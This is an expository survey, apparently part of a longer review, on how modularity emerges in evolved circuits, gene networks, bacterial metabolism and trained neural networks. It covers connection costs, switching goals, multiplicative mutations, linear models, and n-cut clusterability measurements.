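Clune and colleagues also switched the goal between AND and OR, with and without a connection cost, and varied the number of generations between switches. Without the cost, modularity was high only at the best switching rates, but with it, modularity stayed high even when switches were rare. Combining goal switching with the cost gave the highest modularity, significantly higher than the cost with a fixed goal but only modestly higher than switching alone at its best rate.

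Combining switching goals with a connection cost failed in one setting, where the cost counted in every comparison between networks. Most networks then performed badly and had strange wiring, especially if the goal switched quickly. Each switch wiped out much of the advantage of networks that performed well but left connection costs unchanged. The result for switching goals therefore requires a cost that is weaker than the pressure to perform. Under a fixed goal, even a cost that counted in every comparison produced modules.

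### A task with no parts, and the trouble with raw Q

In another experiment, the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. This task can't be split into separate left and right problems, because the answer depends on all eight pixels. The connection cost still raised Q above the level reached under selection for performance alone, though not as far as on the ordinary retina task.

Some of the rise in Q must therefore come from the connection cost itself and not from the structure of the task. Mengistu and colleagues found the same tendency in networks that had not evolved. They generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, and those with lower connection costs tended to have a higher Q. A network with few connections is easier to divide into groups, whatever task it performs.

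For this reason, the raw Q of 0.42 from Clune and colleagues should not be compared with the Qm of 0.35 that Kashtan and Alon reported for the retina under switching goals. Converting one to the other requires the matching random networks, which differ for sparse and dense networks. Even the gap between 0.42 and 0.18 partly reflects a difference in sparseness. The runs with separate left and right inputs are more convincing because they tie the division to the task.

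Lower connection cost does not always bring higher modularity. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes the evolution of reservoirs, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output. Their average connection cost fell exponentially over the generations, but their normalised modularity stayed near 0.44. A chaotic system may not split into independent halves as the retina task does, which could be why modularity did not rise.

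### New patterns while the old ones stay

Selection can also favor separate parts when a network has to do something new without losing what it already does. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) simulated this with gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. Each network had ten genes and started with 20 random connections, some activating and some repressing. From a given starting state, a network could settle into a stable pattern of active and inactive genes. The network's fitness depended on how closely it returned to a target pattern after random disturbances.

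Selection favoured pattern I alone for 500 generations. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce either pattern I or pattern II, depending on where they started. Genes 0–4 had the same states in both patterns, while genes 5–9 had opposite states. In most of the 200 populations, modularity rose after pattern II was added. The modules tended to match the two sets of genes, because connections between the sets made it harder for one to stay constant while the other changed.

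In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's example, the best network had a Q of 0.18 before the second pattern and 0.39 after it. Normalizing each score against 1,000 random networks gave −0.1 and 0.7, so the first network was less modular than an average random one. On their scale, 1 is the highest score among the random networks, whereas on Kashtan and Alon's it is the highest reachable score, so these figures aren't comparable with Qm either.

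Modularity did not rise when selection continued to favour only pattern I. It also did not rise when all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. The modules therefore depended on some genes having to change between patterns while others stayed the same. Adding a third pattern, which divided the genes into smaller groups that changed together, raised modularity further.

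Kashtan and Alon's modules decayed within tens of generations once the goal stopped switching. Here, modularity held steady for at least 10,000 generations because every network had to keep producing both patterns. The modules also made some later changes easier, as a fourth pattern that recombined their existing states evolved much faster than a random pattern did.

These gene networks also differ from the circuits that evolved under switching goals. Those circuits could change from AND to OR only through mutation, whereas a single gene network can produce either pattern with the same connections. Patterns I and II differ only in genes 5–9, so resetting those five genes turns one pattern into the other, and the network then stays in the new pattern. This is closer to an agent that holds its current target in its activations, but it is still only an analogy, because the network settles into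 a pattern and does not plan or act to reach anything.

### Mutations that multiply

Friedlander and colleagues, from Alon's group, kept the goal fixed, put no penalty on connections and changed only the form of the mutations. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength, but Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplying by a random number is closer to biology. Mutations alter bonds between molecules, and their effects on the binding energy roughly add up. Because binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, their effects on strength roughly multiply.

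The simplest case has two numbers, a and b, and a goal of a + b = 1. Mutations that add a random amount leave the population spread along the whole line of solutions, while mutations that multiply by a random factor gather it near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one number is almost zero. If the factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.27, a typical mutation changes a value of 0.5 by about 0.135 but a value of 0.01 by only about 0.003, so a number that becomes small tends to stay small. Multiplying also tends to shrink values, because undoing a halving takes a doubling, and a factor of 2 is rarer than a factor of 0.5. A symmetric version without this bias also gave sparse solutions, so the bias isn't essential.

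The larger model is a network with two layers of connections, in which signals act on regulatory proteins and those proteins act on genes. The matrix B holds the connection strengths of the first layer and A those of the second, and the goal is for the product AB to equal a chosen matrix G. If G is the identity matrix, each signal should affect only its own gene. A modular network with diagonal A and B can achieve this, but so can many non-modular networks. For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and B has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), every signal influences both proteins and every protein influences both genes, yet the unwanted effects cancel exactly and AB is the identity.

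Additive mutations led to tangled solutions of this kind. Multiplicative mutations led to diagonal matrices, whose separate signal paths are as modular as the model allows. When G consisted of separate blocks, A and B developed the same blocks. When G had no zeros, so that every signal had to affect every gene, multiplicative mutations produced sparse matrices but no modules. They therefore produce modules only if the task itself can be divided into separate parts.

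Selection that was too strict also prevented modularity, because the population could no longer escape from non-modular solutions. The time to reach a modular solution grew roughly as the matrix dimension to the power 1.2, so doubling the dimension multiplied the time by about 2.3. These networks are linear, with no nonlinear function between layers. Friedlander and colleagues argue that the mechanism extends to more general networks, but they do not demonstrate it.

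If modules depend on the trap near zero, their result does not conflict with the control in which Clune and colleagues removed connections ten times as often as they added them and got no modules. Clune and colleagues used whole-number weights that changed one step at a time, so no connection could become weak and then stay weak.

### Counterparts in gradient descent

A connection cost carries over most directly to training by gradient descent. An engineer can add a penalty on the weights to the error that gradient descent reduces. The penalty is usually on the size of the weights, because the number of connections changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Such sparsity penalties are common in training, and they can also grow with the distance between neurons.

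Keeping old patterns while adding new ones resembles training a single network on several tasks at once, as Saha and colleagues did with eleven tasks, but only if the old tasks stay in the training objective. If training drops an old task when it moves on to a new one, nothing penalises the network for overwriting what it had learned, and the pressure that Espinosa-Soto and Wagner describe disappears.

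Ordinary gradient descent has no counterpart to multiplying mutations, because its step −η ∂L/∂w does not shrink just because the weight is small. It also would not favour diagonal matrices in the model of Friedlander and colleagues, because rotating the activity of the middle layer and adjusting A and B to compensate leaves AB and the error unchanged. Multiplying mutations act on one connection at a time, so they favour solutions that line up with individual proteins, the model's neurons. Any separation that gradient descent on this error produces could instead lie in subspaces, rather than line up with individual proteins.

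Some training methods multiply weights instead of adding to them. *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* (2020) proposes that multiplicative updates may suit the layered structure of neural networks better than additive ones, and *Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks* (2025) applies them to an image classifier and the language model GPT-2.

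Gradient descent can also behave this way if each weight is itself a product. Suppose w = uv, with u and v starting at the same positive value, and let g be the slope ∂L/∂w. One step with learning rate η changes u by −ηvg and v by −ηug, so w changes by about −η(u² + v²)g, which equals −2ηwg. This change is proportional to w, so small weights move slowly. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) cites a proof that, for a single linear neuron and in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent on such products matches a multiplicative update. It also notes that gradient descent then has a bias towards sparse solutions. But in the simulations of Friedlander and colleagues, sparse networks formed modules only when the goal itself had separate parts.

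## Mathematical models of why switching goals would favour modules, and a test on bacteria

Simulations make it hard to see why switching goals would favour modules, because population size, mutation rules and the choice of parents all act at once. Kashtan and colleagues therefore built a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its goals still switch while sharing sub-problems, but a single table of numbers that changes over time replaces the population of circuits.

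### The linear model

The table is a matrix A with N rows and N columns that turns N inputs into N outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a layer of neurons without the curve f. In a cell, the inputs could be the amounts of N nutrients and the outputs the activity of the genes that use them. A goal consists of a few sets of N input values, each paired with the N outputs that A should produce. The matrix is modular if its non-zero entries form blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

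The fitness of a matrix is

F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

The columns of V are the goal's inputs, the columns of U are the outputs it requires, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The middle term represents the resources needed to build and maintain the system, and the last term is the error. Kashtan and colleagues assume that ε is small, because producing the correct output matters more to an organism than saving resources.

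Instead of simulating mutations, they let every entry change at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness:

dA/dt = r ∂F/∂A

where r is the speed of evolution. Gradient descent in very small steps follows the same equation if training penalises the squares of the weights, so the model describes a very simple trained network as well as an evolving system. Kashtan and colleagues report similar results with a genetic algorithm.

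### A two-by-two case

Suppose that N = 2 and that the goal G₁ is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The first row of A, (a₁₁, a₁₂), produces the first output, so G₁ requires a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The row (1, 0) meets this condition and is modular, since the first output then doesn't depend on the second input. The row (½, ½) also meets it, and its penalty is ε × (¼ + ¼) = ε/2, compared with ε for (1, 0). The second row works the same way, so the fittest matrix under a fixed goal is non-modular, with ½ in every position. A penalty on squares favours many weak connections over a few strong ones, so it works against modules here, unlike the penalty on the number or length of connections in the simulations of Clune and colleagues.

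The sum s = a₁₁ + a₁₂ and the difference d = a₁₁ − a₁₂ change independently of each other. With time measured in units of 1/r, they follow these equations under G₁:

ds/dt = 4(1 − s) − 2εs

dd/dt = −2εd

If ε = 0.01, the sum approaches its target at a rate of about 4, while the difference shrinks at a rate of 0.02, about 200 times more slowly. A row that starts at (0.2, 0.6) reaches (0.30, 0.69) after one unit of time, which gives nearly the right output. It then moves slowly towards (½, ½), reaching only (0.47, 0.52) after 100 units.

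The second goal, G₂, pairs the input (1, −1) with the output (1, −1), which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. On its own it also favours a tangled matrix, with (½, −½) as its first row. Under G₂ the difference d moves quickly to 1 while the sum s hardly changes, the reverse of what happens under G₁. If the goal switches to G₂ after the first unit of time, the first row goes from (0.30, 0.69) to (0.97, 0.00) within one more unit. The only first row that satisfies both goals exactly is (1, 0). The second row approaches (0, 1) in the same way, so switching between the goals leads to a modular matrix.

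If the goal then stays at G₁, the difference decays again. The row is at (0.74, 0.26) after 35 units and (0.52, 0.47) after 150. Modularity disappears in the model as it did in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, but much more slowly.

Kashtan and colleagues prove that, in general, under a goal with k independent input–output pairs, each row of the matrix settles quickly in k directions and moves at the slow rate 2ε in the other N − k. If several goals together supply N independent inputs, switching rapidly among them leaves no slow direction. Modular matrices still have a higher penalty than non-modular ones. In a three-by-three example, the penalty was 5ε for the modular matrix and 3.7ε for the best matrix under a fixed goal.

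### What the model explains and what it leaves out

In the model, the speed-up from switching goals is proportional to 1/ε, so it is largest where evolution under a fixed goal is slowest. The logic circuits showed the same tendency, but Kashtan, Noor and Alon measured the time they took to reach a first perfect solution. In the model, a matrix with a fixed goal gives nearly correct outputs after about one unit of time, and evolution spends the rest of the time reducing the overall size of the matrix's elements. The model therefore explains why a network's structure settles quickly when goals switch, but not why the circuits solved hard problems sooner. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no local peaks on which a population could get stuck, and they expect such peaks to increase the advantage of switching.

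The modules come from what the goals have in common, and switching only leads the matrix to the solution they share. Suppose G₂ required the output (0, 0) for the input (1, −1). The entries of the first row would then have to add up to 1 and have a difference of 0, and switching would lead just as quickly to the non-modular row (½, ½). Two random goals in a larger system usually have no solution in common. The matrix then stays near the point where the two sets of solutions come closest and satisfies neither goal, an outcome that Kashtan and colleagues call "confusion".

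In the two-by-two case, the same matrix satisfies both goals, so nothing has to change at a switch. Training on both input–output pairs at once would produce the same matrix. Kashtan and colleagues list the fact that one matrix can satisfy both goals as a limitation, because a nonlinear system generally cannot meet all of its varying goals at once. For example, no circuit can give a single output that is correct for both AND and OR. They also studied goals that need slightly different modules. In a three-input example, one matrix entry has to be 1 under the first goal and 1.1 under the second, while the block that handles the other two outputs stays the same. The matrix became modular and then switched back and forth between the two versions. The changing entry corresponds to the output neuron's threshold in the retina networks, because both are small parts that depend on the current goal.

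The model also has no middle layer. Each entry of A connects one input to one output, so goals that determine the matrix also determine the wiring. In a linear network with two layers, like that of Friedlander and colleagues, goals determine only the product of the two matrices. Rotating the middle layer's activity changes neither that product nor the sum of squared weights, so switching goals would not push gradient descent toward the version in which each neuron feeds only one output.

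### Searching a tenth of the network

The 2022 team that failed to repeat the retina result proposed a more general argument that also covers nonlinear networks. The team called a switch between two goals modular if a network good at one goal can differ from a network good at the other only in the parameters of one module. When the goal switches, a non-modular network may have to change almost all of its parameters, but a modular one has to change only those in that module. If the module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search for a new solution has a tenth of the dimensions.

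How much time this saves depends on the search method. A blind search of a network with 100 parameters, each with 10 possible values, would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ settings, but a module with 10 of those parameters has only 10¹⁰. Gradient descent close to a solution gains much less. The team tentatively estimated that its search time grows in proportion to something between √D and D, where D is the number of dimensions, so it would be between 3 and 10 times faster with a tenth of the dimensions. The team expected a larger gain further from a solution, where the search can get trapped.

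The saving also requires the change to stay within one module. Lorenz and colleagues describe a calculation by Welch and Waxman, who let each mutation affect only the traits in its own module. Adaptation became faster when only one trait was badly adapted, but could become slower when all the traits were equally badly adapted.

A reader of the team's write-up pointed out a problem with the definition, and the team agreed. A network often has many more parameters than its task needs. If a tenth of them are enough for any task, two networks can do unrelated tasks while differing only in that tenth, so every pair of goals would count as a modular switch.

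The team suspects that repeated switching selects a tangled network tuned to one switch, which is a more damaging objection to the search-size argument. The argument compares a modular network with a typical tangled one, but selection does not pick typical networks. Among the enormous number of tangled networks, some may need even fewer changes than a modular one to switch between the two goals. These networks would be useless for any other change of goal, but that does not matter when the same two goals alternate.

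The work of Clune and colleagues led the team to this objection. Their networks became modular because of a connection cost, and then adapted quickly to a switch their ancestors had never experienced. Modules might help a network cope with unfamiliar changes, while repeated practice on one change produces a network specialised for it. The team had not tested this explanation.

As a remedy, the team proposed random goals that share sub-problems but never recur, so that a tangled network would have no single switch to adapt to. Goals could also recur, the team added, if they did so too rarely for tuning to help. It saw a risk that evolution would fail to keep up with constantly new goals.

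The retina task is too small for this remedy. A network can combine a yes-or-no answer for the left half with one for the right in 16 ways, and only 10 of these depend on both answers. Three sub-problems allow 256 combinations and four allow 65,536, so an experiment would need at least three or four sub-problems to avoid repeating goals for long.

In the linear model, two alternating goals with the same modular structure are enough to guarantee a modular matrix if they supply N independent inputs between them, because only one matrix then fits both. If they supply fewer, many matrices fit, and the one with the lowest penalty need not be modular. Each new random goal with the same modular structure would add inputs until only the modular matrix fit. For nonlinear networks, it is not known how many goals would rule out every network tuned to those particular goals.

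### Bacteria in changing and constant habitats

If the 2009 model applies to living things, organisms in constant surroundings should gradually lose their modules. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, had already looked for this pattern in 117 species of bacteria. In a metabolic network, the nodes are the substances in a cell and the connections are the chemical reactions that turn one substance into another. Parter and colleagues took these networks from KEGG, a public database of genes and reactions, and removed substances, such as water, that take part in so many reactions that they would link almost everything.

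They sorted the species into six classes of habitat and ranked the classes from the most constant, for bacteria that can live only with a host, to the most variable, for soil bacteria. They measured each network's modularity with Qm. Networks from more variable habitats tended to be more modular, with a correlation of 0.63.

Bacteria in variable habitats also have larger metabolic networks, which could explain part of the correlation. When Parter and colleagues reduced all the networks to 60 nodes, the correlation was still 0.59. When they instead controlled for network size statistically, the correlation was 0.24. This was still significant (p = 0.02), but habitat variability then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in modularity that size does not explain. The ranking also depends mostly on three of the six classes, since the other three contained only 3, 4 and 5 species.

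The most persuasive part of the study compares two related bacteria. *E. coli* moves between the gut and the outside world, while *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. Both make a substance called AICAR while producing the amino acid histidine, and both can use it to make purines, which are components of DNA. *E. coli* also has a separate pathway that makes AICAR for purines, and its food determines which pathway it uses. *Buchnera* always has to make histidine, so it can make purines from the resulting AICAR, and evolution has merged the two pathways. The simulations showed a similar loss of separation once a goal stopped switching, although the bacteria are a single example.

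### Two re-analyses

Two later studies attribute the correlation to something other than habitat. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, analysed networks from 1,021 species, with enzymes (the proteins that drive the reactions) as nodes. They found the same rise in modularity with habitat variability, but the number of enzymes also rose with habitat variability. Qm had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of enzymes, even though its normalisation is meant to remove the effect of network size. When they grouped species with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat made a significant difference in 4 of 16 groups, where chance alone would produce about one.

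Zhou and Nakhleh also note errors in the habitat classes. For example, one species listed as dependent on a host lives freely in the sea. They suggest that modularity could instead be the cause, with species that already have modular networks spreading into a wider range of habitats.

Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, kept the habitat classes and 115 of the original species but used newer data on metabolic reactions. With an early version of the reaction data, the correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31. With the latest version it was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The updates had enlarged networks most in species from the most constant habitats, often by adding whole new pathways. In species from more variable habitats, they had more often added links between substances already in the network.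 Such links blur the boundaries between modules, which Takemoto suggests is why the correlation vanished.

Takemoto examined 383 species and concluded that temperature and oxygen may matter more than variability. Bacteria adapted to extreme heat had less modular networks, and Zhou and Nakhleh found the same for heat-loving bacteria. Takemoto also found that bacteria that need oxygen had less modular networks than those that live without it, but Zhou and Nakhleh found the opposite. One study used substances as the nodes of its networks and the other used enzymes, so conclusions about modularity in metabolism may depend on this choice.

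Studies of other organisms have not supported the original hypothesis either. *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems*, a review, describes a study of archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, that found no relation between modularity and habitat variability. Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, also concluded against the hypothesis for flies and mammals.

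Even a reliable correlation would not show that bacteria have modules because modules help them adapt. Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, generated random metabolic networks by computer and required each to support growth on a certain number of carbon sources, up to 89. They defined a module as a set of reactions whose rates can change only in fixed proportion to one another. The more carbon sources a network had to handle, the more modules it contained. No goals switched during the sampling, and nothing selected for quick adaptation. Like the matrix in the two-by-two case, each network had to meet all its requirements with the same wiring, and modules followed from that. The metabolism of *E. coli* was still significantly more modular than the most versatile random networks, so versatility in this model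 does not explain all of its modularity.

Takemoto calls the effect of habitat an open question and argues that settling it requires a better definition of habitat variability. The six classes measure how much a habitat varies, but Kashtan and Alon's simulations require demands that keep recombining the same sub-goals. Parter and colleagues argue that bacteria face such demands, because nutrients such as histidine are only sometimes in the food, but neither their ranking nor the re-analyses measured how often this happens in each habitat.

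## Measuring modularity in the weights of trained networks

Whether bacteria looked modular depended partly on whether researchers treated substances or enzymes as the nodes of the network. In a trained neural network, the neurons are the obvious nodes, and any groups have to be identified from the sizes of the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) developed a way to measure this grouping, and several later studies adapted it.

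### From weights to a score

The first step is to turn the network into a weighted graph. Every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and an edge joins any two connected neurons in adjacent layers. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so −0.8 counts the same as 0.8. The graph omits the neurons' bias terms, and building it doesn't require running the network on any data.

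The normalized cut, or n-cut, then scores a division of the graph into groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges between group i and the rest of the network. The group's volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the edge weights at each of its neurons, so an edge inside the group counts twice. Each term is the share of a group's volume that comes from edges leading out of the group.

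In the two joined triangles that illustrated Q, every edge has weight 1. The neurons of each triangle have 2, 2 and 3 edges, so each triangle has a volume of 7. One edge joins the triangles, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. Moving one of the bridging neurons into the wrong group leaves a pair with volume 4 and a group of four with volume 10, joined by two edges, and the n-cut rises to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.7. Unlike Q, the n-cut is low when a division is good.

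Putting all six neurons in one group gives an n-cut of 0, so scores are comparable only between divisions into the same number of groups. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for their main results, and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups but not with 2. With 12 groups, the n-cut lies between 0 and 12. In a network without structure, 12 groups of equal volume would each have about 11/12 of their weight going to other groups, for an n-cut of about 11. The fully connected networks in the study scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

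Finding the division with the lowest n-cut would take far too long for a network of this size, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the table of edge weights, and let D be a diagonal table that lists the total edge weight dᵢ at each neuron. The method looks for lists of numbers u, one number per neuron, that solve

(D − A)u = λDu

For each solution, λ = Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / Σ dᵢuᵢ², where the first sum runs over the edges. λ is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The solution with the smallest λ gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't divide the network. For the two triangles, the solution with the next smallest λ (≈ 0.20) gives the neurons the numbers 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1, so the sign of a neuron's number shows which triangle it belongs to.

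For 12 groups, the method takes the 12 solutions with the smallest λ, which gives each neuron 12 coordinates. A standard algorithm, k-means, then places 12 centres among these points, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats these last two steps. The result depends on the random starting positions and may not be the best division, so a network's n-cut in this work is the score of the division the algorithm found.

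A network can have a low n-cut even if its weights are not organised in any way. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, some division will cut mostly small weights, wherever the large ones lie. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of the network, randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy, and clustered every copy the same way. They call a network's own n-cut its absolute clusterability, and how that n-cut compares with those of the shuffled copies its relative clusterability. If the network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the one-sided p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

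The shuffle is a looser control than the one used for Qm. Kashtan and Alon's random networks kept the number of connections at each node, while a shuffled layer keeps only its collection of weights. If training gives some neurons stronger connections overall than others, shuffling removes that difference along with any groups, so a change in the score could come from losing either one.

### Results by type of network

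The simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained some normally and others with dropout, which turns off a random half of the neurons at each training step, or with a penalty on either the absolute size (L1) or the square (L2) of the weights. They scored each network, pruned it by setting 90% of its weights to zero over the course of further training, and scored it again. They chose pruning because Clune and colleagues had argued that pressure to use fewer connections produces modules in living things.

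They also tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each layer consists of channels, which each record where one pattern appears. Each channel is a node in the graph, and the weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that connects them. The smallest network had three convolutional layers. A larger one, a VGG network, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The other six were published networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These were two VGG networks, three ResNets and Inception-V3.

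| Network | Compared with untrained networks | Compared with its shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | More clusterable, except with an L1 penalty and pruning | Dropout raised relative clusterability. L1 and L2 penalties lowered it |
| Small convolutional, same images | More clusterable, except with an L2 penalty and pruning | Pruning did not help. An L2 penalty without pruning did |
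| VGG, CIFAR-10 | More clusterable only after pruning, and not with an L2 penalty alone | Mostly no more clusterable. The exceptions had both dropout and pruning |
| Six ImageNet networks | Not part of the comparison | All more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies |

The results for fully connected networks support the claim that ordinary training can produce groups. Dropout seems to matter most, since it raised both absolute and relative clusterability. Pruning lowered the n-cut, but some of that follows from sparseness, as in the evolved networks with low connection costs. To test whether sparseness explained the whole drop, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, which kept the pattern of connections but rearranged their strengths. They concluded that the arrangement of the strengths also contributed to the low n-cut. They also varied whether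 networks could memorise a set of random images, and found that clusterability developed alongside learning.

The CIFAR-10 networks are the main exception. Without pruning, they were no more clusterable after training than before, although they classified 86–90% of test images correctly. A network can therefore learn this task well without becoming more clusterable.

The ImageNet result is the broadest, because the networks came from three families and nobody trained them to be modular. Inception-V3 has layers split into parallel branches with no connections between them, and Filan and colleagues attribute its low absolute n-cut to this design. *Branch Specialization*, an article in the online journal Distill, reports that neurons with related functions tend to collect in the same branch. It also presents evidence of similar groupings in vision networks without branches, which would fit the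 low n-cuts of the ResNets and VGGs relative to their shuffles. Still, a lower n-cut than 99 of 100 shuffles shows only that the difference is unlikely to be chance, and even a small difference passes that test if the shuffled copies all score nearly the same.

### Tasks made of two independent halves

Filan and colleagues made a counterpart of the retina task for networks trained by gradient descent by squeezing two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In the "same" version, both digits belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In the "diff" version, the digits were unrelated, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so the answer for a 7 and an 8 was 5. A network trained on "diff" could process the two digits in separate groups of neurons that connect only for the final addition, while a network trained on "same" could combine evidence from both digits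 from the start.

The "diff" networks were more clusterable than the "same" networks relative to their shuffles, as predicted, but not in absolute terms. Pairs of clothing pictures gave the same result. Convolutional networks treat patterns alike wherever they appear, so in their version of the experiment the two pictures occupied separate input channels instead of sharing one frame. The convolutional "diff" networks were somewhat more clusterable both relative to their shuffles and in absolute terms. Training a network to compute several polynomials at once also raised clusterability, while mixing two unrelated sets of images gave ambiguous results.

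So separable tasks push the weights in the expected direction, but weakly. The two versions also differ in difficulty. Fully connected networks reached around 99% accuracy on the "same" digits and 92% on the "diff" digits, and on clothing they reached 93–94% on "same" and 71–72% on "diff". Harder tasks might change the weights in ways that have nothing to do with the two halves. An n-cut also doesn't show whether the clusters match the left and right pictures, and such a match was the more convincing part of the evidence from Clune and colleagues' evolved networks.

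### How the choice of graph and score affects the answer

Dividing by volume normally keeps trivial divisions from getting a low n-cut. A single neuron on its own sends all of its weight outside its group, so its term is 1, the worst possible. But a small group of neurons that has lost nearly all its connections to the rest of the network can still produce a low n-cut. In some networks trained with an L2 penalty, the algorithm separated such groups and left the rest in one piece, giving an n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues judged that these scores did not reflect how clusterable the rest of the network was, so they retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

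Discarding the lowest scores can't have exaggerated the findings, because it made those networks look less clusterable. Milder cases are harder to notice. Suppose a structureless network, which would score about 11, contains one isolated pair of neurons. If the pair becomes its own group, it contributes 0, the other 11 groups each send about 10/11 of their weight outside, and the n-cut falls to about 10. Shuffling would often reconnect the pair, so the network could look relatively clusterable because of two neurons that do almost nothing.

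Converting weights into a graph raises another problem, because the n-cut can change even when the function the network computes does not. Many networks use the ReLU curve, which outputs 0 for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10, along with its constant, and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output the same. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 from group A and one outgoing weight of 1 to group B, so that it belongs equally to both. After the rescaling, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and the neuron clearly belongs to group A. Penalties on the weights discourage such lopsided scaling but don't rule it out. Filan and colleagues did find that, for convolutional networks, switching to the square root of a filter's summed squares as its measure gave essentially the same results.

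A stronger objection concerns the whole finding, but it has been published only second-hand. The 2022 team that tried to repeat the retina experiment reported that, according to Daniel Filan, a rerun with a different measure of modularity had shown none beyond what chance would produce. The team named neither the measure nor any numbers. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan still concludes that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones and often more clusterable than networks with the same distribution of weights. The negative result is therefore hard to weigh, but it is plausible because the team's own measurements also depended on the method. A measure based on the sizes of weights and one based on how strongly neurons respond to one another gave such different results that one could show significant modularity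 where the other showed none.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, met the same difficulty when they grouped neurons by similar behaviour instead of by weights. They used upstream measures, based on how neurons relate to the input, and downstream measures, based on how neurons relate to the output. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together, but upstream and downstream measures hardly agreed at all. A network's neurons may therefore form one set of groups by what they detect and a different set by what they affect. The paper also confirmed the effect of dropout, which greatly increased modularity by its measures, while penalties on the weights had smaller effects.

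### Whether the clusters have jobs of their own

Clusters in the weights would matter more if each did a recognisable part of the task. The group that made the n-cut measurements tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). They divided image classifiers into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks, and examined the part of each cluster that lay in one layer. They compared each part with 19 random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. They also tried grouping neurons by how strongly their activations were correlated, and clustering the network one layer at a time.

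Hod and colleagues tested each cluster in two ways. First, they disabled it by setting all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They called the cluster important if accuracy fell more than it did when they disabled random groups of neurons, and coherent with respect to class if accuracy fell unevenly across classes, for example far more for "truck" than for "bird". Second, they used gradient descent to create an image that excited the whole cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all of a cluster's neurons at once, the neurons probably respond to related features.

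They summed up each network with two numbers. One compares a typical cluster with the average random group. The other, the Fisher statistic, ranks each cluster in a set of 20 made up of itself and 19 random groups, then averages −log p over the clusters, where p is the rank divided by 20. Random groups would score 0.98 on average. The logarithm gives top ranks a lot of weight, so the statistic can be above chance even when most clusters are unimportant. If 3 of 10 clusters did more damage than all of their random groups and the other 7 did less than all of theirs, it would be about 1.1.

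Clusters drawn from the weights of the CIFAR-10 networks had a Fisher statistic of 1.50 for loss of accuracy, so unusually important clusters were more common than expected by chance. But the typical cluster scored 0.68, on a scale where 1 means equal to a random group, which corresponds to roughly half the damage a random group does. The clearest success was VGG-16 on ImageNet, with a Fisher statistic of 2.54 and a typical score of 1.21, or roughly one and a half times the damage of a random group. ResNet-18 had a Fisher statistic of 1.42, but its typical cluster did slightly less damage than a random group.

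The class test found almost no evidence that clusters specialize in particular classes. In most conditions, disabling a cluster spread the damage across classes more evenly than disabling random neurons did. The image test gave more positive results. In VGG-16, a single image could excite a typical cluster roughly 9% more strongly than a random group. In the CIFAR-10 networks, an image could excite clusters based on activations nearly twice as strongly as random groups, but the typical cluster based on weights across the whole network scored below random groups. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to do coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. This fits the common understanding of vision networks, in which edges, textures and shapes serve many classes.

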